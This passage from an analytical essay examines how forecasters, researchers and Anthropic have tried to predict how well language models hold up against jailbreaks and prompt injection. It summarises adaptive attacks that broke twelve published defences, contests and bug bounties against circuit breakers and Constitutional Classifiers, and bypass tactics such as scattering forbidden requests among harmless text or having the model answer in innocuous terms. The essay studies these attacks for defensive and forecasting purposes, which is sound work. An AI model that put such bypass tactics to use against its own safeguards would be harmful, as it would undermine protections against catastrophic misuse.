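Li and colleagues caution against comparing the human and automated figures directly. The human testers could send several messages, and more than 90% of their successes took more than one. The automated attacks could send only one, although two of them could use the model's internal workings. The ranking of the two models is still informative, because Cygnet did better than the basic version in the automated tests but worse against people. A forecaster relying on the automated scores would have picked the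 wrong model as safer.

A prize contest that autumn made circuit breakers look much stronger. Gray Swan (2024), the company behind Cygnet, counted 631 participants, who competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 100,000 jailbreak attempts on 25 models. A participant had to find jailbreaks for three harmful requests for a model to count as jailbroken (*Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*). The Center for AI Safety, which had helped develop circuit breakers, reported in *AISN #45* (2024) that it took 20,000 attempts to jailbreak a model trained with them.

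One in 20,000 contest attempts (0.005%) succeeded, yet Scale's testers got Cygnet to comply with most of their requests. The two results measure different things. The contest figure counts every attempt by every participant, including novices, and participants could send only one message per attempt. Scale counted the requests that at least one expert eventually got Cygnet to fulfill in conversation. Hendrycks told the Manifold traders that robustness to single messages was looking promising, which left conversations to deal with by the end of the year. Conversations mattered more for davidad's definition of "solved", because real users can send more than one message.

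Circuit breakers also made the model less useful. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) found that they raised the model's refusal rate on one large set of harmless prompts from 4% to 38.5%. One of Scale's testers complained that even a question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. The capability tests in the original paper had not detected this problem, which a company choosing safeguards for a product would have had to consider.

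### Carlini's questionnaire and a market with seven traders

In November 2024, Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who broke the thirteen image defences, took a more systematic approach in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). He complained that people held confident opinions about AI that were too vague to refute. He thought the same people would have been just as confident five years earlier, and completely wrong.

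Carlini wrote roughly 30 questions whose answers would be known later. For half of them, readers gave the probability that something would happen. For the rest, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. The ranges make overconfidence measurable, because nine out of ten of a well-calibrated person's ranges will contain the answer. If only six out of ten do, the ranges were too narrow. Carlini offered to email readers every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how accurate their predictions had been so far.

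One of his questions asked about a state-of-the-art open-weight model that could reliably withstand both jailbreaks and prompt injection. He took "reliably withstand" to mean that no research papers show how to break the model, people generally agree that breaking it is hard, and it has been out for a while. He did not require perfection, and he gave Linux, Chrome and Word as examples of software that already reliably withstands attacks.

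This standard is more concrete than "solved in principle", but still leaves room for dispute. Researchers regularly publish ways to attack Chrome and Linux, so a judge who applied the first part literally would fail them too. Ordinary software stays safe enough largely because its developers keep patching it, but a developer can't patch downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A judge who relied on the comparison with Chrome might therefore accept a model that a literal judge would reject.

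The question also requires fixes for both jailbreaks and prompt injection. If jailbreaks had a 50% chance of being fixed by some date and prompt injection had a 40% chance, the chance of both being fixed could not exceed 40%, and would be 20% if the two were independent. The model must also have been out for a while, so it would have to be released some months before the stated deadline.

Someone reused Carlini's wording for a Manifold market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* ("SOTA" means state of the art). The first column of figures below gives the market's prices, and the other two are calculated from them.

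| Deadline | Price | Chance of a fix since the previous deadline | Same chance, if there was no fix before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| January 2027 | 51% | 29% | 37% |
| January 2028 | 57% | 6% | 12% |
| January 2029 | 76% | 19% | 44% |
| January 2030 | 83% | 7% | 29% |

The last column shows that the prices did not amount to a considered forecast. They implied that, if the problem was still open, a fix was three times as likely in 2026 as in 2027, and nearly four times as likely in 2028 as in 2027. This pattern is hard to justify, and it probably arose because only seven people traded, with 116 units of play money between them. In such a thin market, one person can move the price for a single date with a small trade, and nobody gains much by correcting it.

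The first deadline passed without the kind of fix Carlini described. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* on December 1 that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every frontier model it tested. Over six months, the time some models could resist had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The 51% for January 2027 also looks much too high, with less than a month to go. A qualifying model would already have to be out and be known for being hard to break. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security researcher Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem at Infosecurity Europe 2026. He explained that language models process their instructions and any outside text as one sequence, with no reliable way to give one part authority over another.

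Even a clear No is weak evidence about the quality of a single forecast. Suppose one person gave a fix by January 2026 a 5% chance and another gave it 22%. They had assigned 95% and 78% to what happened, so the result favours the first person by a factor of only 0.95/0.78, or about 1.2. Telling good forecasters from poor ones requires many resolved questions, which is a good reason for a questionnaire with 30 of them.

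### What Jagielski's poll implied

Jagielski polled 22 researchers at the ICLR conference in April 2025. About half named a coding agent that writes malicious code as the worst outcome to expect, and about half named leaks of private data. He remembered only one participant, Edoardo Debenedetti, mentioning defences, and Debenedetti had led the development of a defence.

Jagielski noted that an answer to his question combines several predictions: where companies will deploy agents, how far people will trust them, whether defences will work, and whether attackers will bother. An outsider cannot work out any one of these predictions from the combined answer. For example, two researchers could both see a 5% chance of a serious incident (an invented figure) but disagree about whether defences will work.

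| | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies deploy agents widely | 50% | 90% |
| People trust them with important tasks | 50% | 80% |
| No defence stops the attack | 100% | 10% |
| Attackers try | 20% | 70% |
| Serious incident | 5% | 5% |

Researchers A and B would give the same answer to the poll, even though A is certain that no fix will arrive and B is fairly sure that one will.

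If the researchers did expect 2025 to end without a fix, they were right. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reported a December warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection might never be fixed in the way that a similar weakness in databases was. But most of the researchers had not stated their expectation, and those who stayed silent risked nothing if they were wrong. Jagielski planned to return to the answers at the end of the year.

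### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Four of the people Jagielski had asked, including Carlini, later worked on *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by attacking them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They complained that developers usually tested a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to it. In their view, this made evaluation worse than it had been for image classifiers ten years earlier.

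They chose an attack to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The results below show the share of test cases in which the attack eventually worked, except for Data Sentinel, which needed a different measure.

| Type of defence | Name | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Added instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
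| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Extra training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Extra training | StruQ | 100% |
| Extra training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | over 90% |
| Separate detector | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| Separate detector | Model Armor | over 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

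When they were introduced, most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on a standard set of recorded attacks. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate on recorded attacks was as low as 1%. The figure for MELON assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, but without that knowledge the attack still succeeded in 76% of cases.

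Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who collectively defeated every challenge. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of cases that both it and people attempted, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer who ran only the search would have concluded that nearly a third of these cases were safe.

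The defences in the table can't be ranked against each other because they faced different tests. The table also doesn't show how many resources the attacks would take in practice. Nasr's group deliberately ignored this and, for the detectors, let the attacking program see how suspicious each attempt had looked. An attacker with less feedback might need far longer, and a company might close the account first. The results show that all twelve defences can be broken, but a breakable defence can still make attacks impractical for most people. Nasr and his colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

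The main difficulty for forecasters is that a single attack can disprove a claimed fix, while confirming one means waiting for strong attacks to fail. The answer to a forecasting question about circuit breakers would have depended heavily on the question's closing date. In June 2024 the published attack success rates were close to zero. By early August, human testers had jailbroken Cygnet on 70.4% of the requests they tried, and in October 2025 Nasr's group reported a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with an automated attack. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96% in about three months.

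If a question sets only a deadline, a defence that nobody has seriously attacked by then can count as a fix.

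## Predicting robustness from computing power, attempts and testing time

The contest, the markets and the poll relied mostly on people's judgment, but researchers have also tried to calculate an answer. They measure a system's robustness at several levels of a measurable quantity, such as computing power, then fit a curve and extend it to a level nobody has tested. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for image classifiers. For language models, researchers have extrapolated from model size and training, the time a model spends thinking, the number of attack attempts, and the hours experts need to break a system. All four methods can produce a forecast before release, but it covers only the kinds of attack used to fit the curve.

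### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied what happens when attackers and defenders both get more computing power. They used models from two open-weight families, ranging from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker added a short string of text to the input and succeeded if this changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

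Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. In tests on labeling film reviews as positive or negative, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one of the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares three sizes of a newer model under two attacks and also finds that the benefit of size depended on the attack.

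Attackers got steadier returns from computing power. Howe and colleagues fitted this relationship:

ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a.

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the computing power spent on the attack, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose a is 0.5 (an invented value) and an attack succeeds 2% of the time. With 100 times the computing power, the odds rise tenfold and the success rate reaches 17%, and with 10,000 times the computing power it reaches 67%.

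Defenders can respond with adversarial training, the method that worked best for image classifiers. Five rounds of it cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models learned from fewer examples, but their training took more computing power overall.

Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender trained for longer. They plotted the attacker's computing power against the defender's on logarithmic scales and found a slope below 1 for every model size. If the slope is s, the attacker needs 2^s times as much computing power when the defender doubles the training. With an invented slope of 0.6, that is about 1.5 times as much.

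After ten doublings, each side has 1,024 times its original budget, but the attacker needs only 64 times its original budget to keep succeeding 2% of the time. The attacker has 16 times what it needs, so its success rate rises. In these experiments, attackers gained more than defenders from each doubling.

The slope compares how fast the attacker's and defender's computing needs grow, not their totals. The defender trains the model once to protect every user, while the attacker's figure is the computing power needed to break a single input. Even if the attacker's needs grow more slowly than the defender's, attacks can still require more computing power than most people have.

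The attackers' advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggested that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, but they gave no model size or date, so nobody can check the prediction. They also extrapolated from models much smaller than the ones leading companies now release.

The defenders' results also depended on where the attacker placed the string. The models had trained against strings at the end of the input. Larger models kept most of their resistance when the string came slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted a string at the very beginning.

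### Thinking time

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and a developer can let it write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer thinking makes a model harder to attack. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

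In one group of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage. The attacker controlled that passage and tried, for example, to make the model answer 42. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model thought longer. Prompt injections on a web page followed the same pattern, and in most settings the success rate reached zero. In a few tests it rose before it fell, probably because a model that hardly thinks cannot follow a complicated malicious instruction.

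An automated attacker that rephrased requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking tested. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules. Longer thinking helps a model apply clear rules but doesn't resolve ambiguity in them. Much of the information also has harmless uses, so once the attacker had removed the signs of bad intent, an answer might not break OpenAI's policy, even though the automated grader counted it as harmful.

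Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful attacks at each level, then tried them at the other levels.

| Level of thinking | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

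The setting with the most thinking took about twice as many attempts to break as the setting with the least. The three settings in between hardly differ, and with 20 successes per setting, chance could easily shift each average by a fifth. The table supports a forecast that more thinking will help somewhat, but not a precise curve of attempts against thinking.

Zaremba and colleagues also found an attack that made the model think less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. At nearly every setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in a typical case, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

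In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They raised the limit on thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of injected instructions at 100 tokens and about 75% at 16,000. As in OpenAI's study, raising the limit did not clearly improve robustness against harmful requests.

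The result reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the model's reasoning. They counted a failure whenever the malicious text appeared in the reasoning, regardless of the final answer. By this measure, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. Each extra token is another chance for something harmful to appear, just as each extra attempt is another chance for an attack to work. Malicious text in the reasoning does not necessarily cause damage, but it could if it includes a secret the model was supposed to protect.

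In experiments across several models and attacks, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking added most to the robustness of models that were already robust. A forecaster therefore can't apply the rate of improvement measured on one model to a less robust one. Thinking time appeals to developers mainly because they can increase it after release, without retraining, for the tasks where a mistake would be most serious.

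### Number of attempts

Some requests are much easier to get past a model than others, but the basic formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The easy requests succeed early, so the share of requests that have succeeded rises more slowly once mostly hard ones remain.

Prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Suppose, as a simple hypothetical, that each attempt has a 9.3% chance of success in half of the scenarios and a 0.1% chance in the other half. The average success rates would then be 4.7%, 32% and 55%, which is close to the actual figures.

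Earlier researchers described such curves as power laws with a fixed exponent. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes this for an attack that repeats a refused request with small random changes. In his model, a request of difficulty E succeeds with probability e^(−E) per attempt, and difficulty follows a bell curve across requests.

For one open model with 7 billion parameters, the average difficulty was 4.40, with a standard deviation of 1.76. A typical request therefore has a 1.2% chance of succeeding per attempt, and one that is two standard deviations harder has a 0.036% chance. Over 100 attempts, the typical request has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 4% for the harder one. Over 10,000 attempts, the harder request's chance rises to 97%.

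According to Biroli's model, the share of requests that the attacker has not yet broken falls faster than a power law with a fixed exponent would predict, so a forecaster who used the fixed exponent would overestimate how many requests stay safe. Biroli fitted his model to tests with 100 random variations of each request and 300 answers to each variation. He then successfully predicted the results of a separate test with 10,000 variations and one answer to each. The tests covered five small open models, and the theory does not apply to attackers who learn from each refusal.

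### Failures too rare to appear in a test

After release, a model receives many new queries as well as repeated attempts at old ones. A developer may see no failures in a thousand test queries, then receive millions of queries from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for predicting failures at that larger scale.

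The method starts from the fact that a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it produced none in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance, p, for every test query. They can sample many answers, or they can read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then take the ten queries with the highest values of p and convert each value into a score:

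ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of the share of queries with a higher score is roughly a straight line in ψ. Jones and colleagues justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample and that engineers use to estimate rare floods. If only one query in n scores above ψ, then

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where a and b come from fitting the line to the ten highest scores. Rearranging gives

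−ln p = C × n^(−k),

with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Since a is negative, k is positive, and −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of the table below (the numbers are invented). The value of −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives the remaining rows.

| Queries | Chance of harm from the most dangerous query | −ln p |
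|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 2.7 |

On this curve, a developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of seeing a harmful answer. If users then sent 100,000 such queries once each, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be about 10%, even though no single query would be very dangerous.

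Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how dangerous the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250.

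The typical forecast was better than the average error suggests, since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value and some of the others missed by far more, which raised the average. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding on a release, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

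Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether more than half of the answers to the most dangerous query would contain the term.

The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They also did not forecast beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries. The method is therefore best suited to accidents and unskilled misuse, where past queries are reasonably good predictors of future ones.

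### Hours of expert work

Developers worry most about skilled, persistent attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, records how long its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains its first public analysis of the trends. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time needed rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, had described a similar rise, from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

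A 42-fold increase in six months is a doubling about every five weeks. At that rate, the time would have reached 294 hours, more than seven working weeks, after another six months. But in May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

The comparison is inexact because the time depends heavily on the subject. Davies said his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. That 30-fold gap is nearly as large as the increase over six months. Companies had worked hardest on a narrow set of biological requests, so a trend for those requests is weak evidence about hacking. Safeguards also vary greatly between companies, and forecasters have only two published times from which to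 estimate a trend.

Later tests on hacking also found some universal jailbreaks within hours. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the institute had found such jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them before releasing the model, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

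Hours of work also stop being a useful measure when attackers automate the work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks. It worked against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, safeguards that had allowed only one complete success in more than 3,700 hours of human attacks.

A forecaster could have used the record of human attempts, one success in 3,700 hours, to estimate that an expert had about a 2.7% chance of breaking the classifiers in 100 hours (1 − e^(−100/3,700)). That estimate may have been sound for people using the methods of the time, but it did not apply to the new attack, which depends more on computing power and many queries than on an expert's time.

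### From one version to the next

A developer might predict a new model's robustness from the models before it. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tests a similar approach on 79 models from many companies. The method sends a new model a small sample of test prompts, finds the known models that gave the most similar answers, and combines their attack success rates with the new model's own results. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, it identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.25. This saves most of the testing, but it predicts results only for attacks that researchers have already tried on other models.

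Simply extrapolating from the past can fail badly, as tests of three recent Claude models show. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for the two kinds of attack used on all three models.

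| Model, oldest first | Automated search | Single persuasive message | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.52% | 3.00% | 5.76% |
| Fable 5 | 5.02% | 0.42% | 2.72% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.75% | 7.63% | 8.19% |

The combined rate fell by half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. A forecaster who expected it to halve again would have predicted about 1.3% for Fable 5.1, but the measured rate was more than six times as high.

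Part of the increase may come from the test itself, because Franco used a newer AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. But a generally stronger attacker should have done better at both kinds of attack, and the rise was very uneven. Among the requests that drew a reply, the success rate of automated search rose from 9.7% against Fable 5 to 12.1% against Fable 5.1, while the rate for single persuasive messages rose from 0.7% to 9.5%. This suggests that Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade, unless the new attacker was much better at persuasion in particular.

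The combined rate also hides large differences between subjects. Persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 for 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable on technical subjects such as ransomware, where both Fable models had rates near zero. A forecast of the combined jailbreak rate could be correct even if the rate for the most dangerous subject moved in the opposite direction.

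A low success rate may also be less reassuring for a stronger model, because a jailbreak does less damage to the quality of its answers. Many jailbreaks disguise a request with codes or elaborate stories, and the model has to work through the disguise as well as the problem. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured the loss in answer quality with 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions.

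Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, thinking for as long as it could, lost only 7.7%. If attackers break both models equally often, Opus 4.6 keeps a share of its ability 1.4 times as large as Haiku 4.5's after a successful attack, and it was the more capable model to begin with. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that beat Anthropic's classifiers, lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%.

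Longer thinking also reduced the loss in performance, so it can help an attacker who has already got past the safeguards. The loss was greater on questions that needed more reasoning. In an early experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Attackers may therefore still find long tasks harder, but Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

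### When a new kind of attack appears

A sensible attacker uses whichever method works best, so the success rate that matters is the highest among the known kinds of attack. Even if all the known rates fall smoothly for years, the highest rate can jump when somebody invents a new kind. The earlier measurements contain no information about the new attack's success rate, so more of them would not have improved the forecast.

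Even a known attack's success rate can change once a model is in use. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. The new prompts gave the model a personality and had nothing to do with safety. In the most extreme case, the success rate rose from 2% to 58%. In another, the rate fell from 54% with no added prompt to 2% with one. The models were older, small open ones, and these results were the most extreme of many comparisons, but in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one ordinary prompt made the attack more successful. Companies that build products on a model write their own system prompts, so the developer's tests may not cover any of those prompts.

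A forecaster can allow for new kinds of attack by adding them as a separate risk. Let q be the chance, according to the fitted curve, that known attacks will defeat a safeguard by a given date. Suppose that new attacks capable of defeating it appear at random, λ times a year on average. Over T years, the chance that the safeguard fails is

1 − (1 − q) × e^(−λT).

If a curve gives a 10% chance of failure within six months, and a new attack of this strength appears once every two years on average, the chance rises to 30%. If one appears every year on average, the chance is 45%. Forecasters can only estimate λ, the rate of such attacks, roughly, from how long earlier safeguards lasted once skilled people started attacking them. But using the curve alone amounts to setting λ to zero.

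## Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards and its dated safety goals

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to hold back any model that could substantially help people cause a catastrophe until it had strong enough safeguards, which it had not yet built. For biological and chemical weapons, that meant finding a defence against jailbreaks, and Anthropic had one running by May 2025. Nine months later it replaced the promise with a list of dated goals and a public log of its progress. The log gives outsiders a rare chance to compare a developer's safety forecasts with what happened.

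### The forecast inside a conditional promise

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little advantage over a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own.

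Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to let world-class experts attack it for at least "many dozens of hours" per dangerous subject. The model would pass if the experts failed to extract information that significantly enabled a catastrophe. After release, Anthropic also had to detect misuse automatically and patch dangerous jailbreaks promptly. If it learned to build more capable models faster than it could meet these requirements, it would pause training or delay the release. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford such a pause or delay.

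Anthropic's promise set no date for the fix, but the company expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a real constraint "in the next year or two", meaning between September 2024 and September 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic added that complying "in time" would take intense research and engineering effort. It gave no probability of success, but the promise also implied a forecast that a good enough defence was achievable by about the time the danger arrived. Otherwise, Anthropic would in effect have been promising to stop releasing better models within two years.

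The policy also depended on a short-range forecast of capabilities. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to flag a model at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, so that a model that had just passed one test would face the next before reaching that level. Anthropic conceded in the October 2024 entry of the policy's version history that its techniques could not predict this margin with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on rough predictions instead.

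The same entry includes a plan for the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic was still building. The plan had four layers:

- vetting of customers who need looser restrictions
- classifiers that check requests and answers in real time
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards
- a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks

The last two layers are useful only if some attacks get past the classifiers, so Anthropic expected the classifiers to fail sometimes when it made this non-binding plan.

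### How the classifiers work

The real-time layer became the Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which subjects are allowed and forbidden. For example, the rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid explaining how to purify restricted ones.

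A language model without safety training then writes requests in every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic uses all of these examples, together with ordinary harmless text, to train one classifier that checks users' messages and another that checks the model's responses.

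The output classifier works while the answer is still appearing. After each token it estimates the probability, p, that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if p passes a threshold. For an answer of T tokens, the main part of the training penalty is

−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln p_T

if the answer is harmful, and the same sum with 1 − p in place of p if it is harmless. A harmful answer adds to the penalty at every token where the classifier remains unsuspicious, so training rewards early detection. As training proceeds, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace each estimate with the highest one so far. This matches real use, in which the system cannot take back a decision to stop.

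Because the rules are in plain language, Anthropic can add a forbidden subject or a new kind of attack, generate new examples and retrain. A forecaster therefore has to consider both whether anyone can break this defence and how quickly Anthropic can repair it.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

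The participants submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When graders required detail similar to the unprotected model's, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across several reports. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered.

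This prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers and many more examples of harmless requests.

| | Prototype | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | About 183 people | Automated jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked, against 14% without classifiers |
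| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing cost | Too high for practical use | 23.7% |

The best evidence from human attackers thus concerned a system unfit for release, and the releasable system had faced only automated attacks. Automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find, as happened when Cygnet did well against them and then failed against Scale AI's human testers.

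Anthropic partly closed the gap in February 2025, when it invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's research post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

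One success in the second test was well within the range that the first test allowed, so a forecaster should have been prepared for it. If attackers find nothing in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, by the rule for a test with no successes in n trials. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce three or four. This calculation is only a rough guide because the two systems differed.

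Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in real use it could update them and investigate suspicious accounts. However, a real attacker could keep trying for longer than seven days.

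Willison objected to the goal of the original bug bounty because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of detailed answers at all of N independent steps is 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps.

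The same formula partly supports Willison's objection. Someone who already knows four of the ten steps needs only six answers, and the chance of getting them all is nearly 5%. Partial failures therefore matter more for people with some training than for complete novices. Attackers can also try again or combine several jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues offered their model as an illustration, not an estimate.

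### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, describe the next generation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further attacks on the old design had revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless material, or have the model answer in terms that looked innocent to anyone who had not seen the request. Both methods exploited the old output classifier, which never saw the user's side of the conversation.

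An "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with the request, but it took 50% more compute to run than the old pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by having a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. This simple formula uses the main model's own activations to calculate how harmful the exchange looks, and it takes almost no extra compute.

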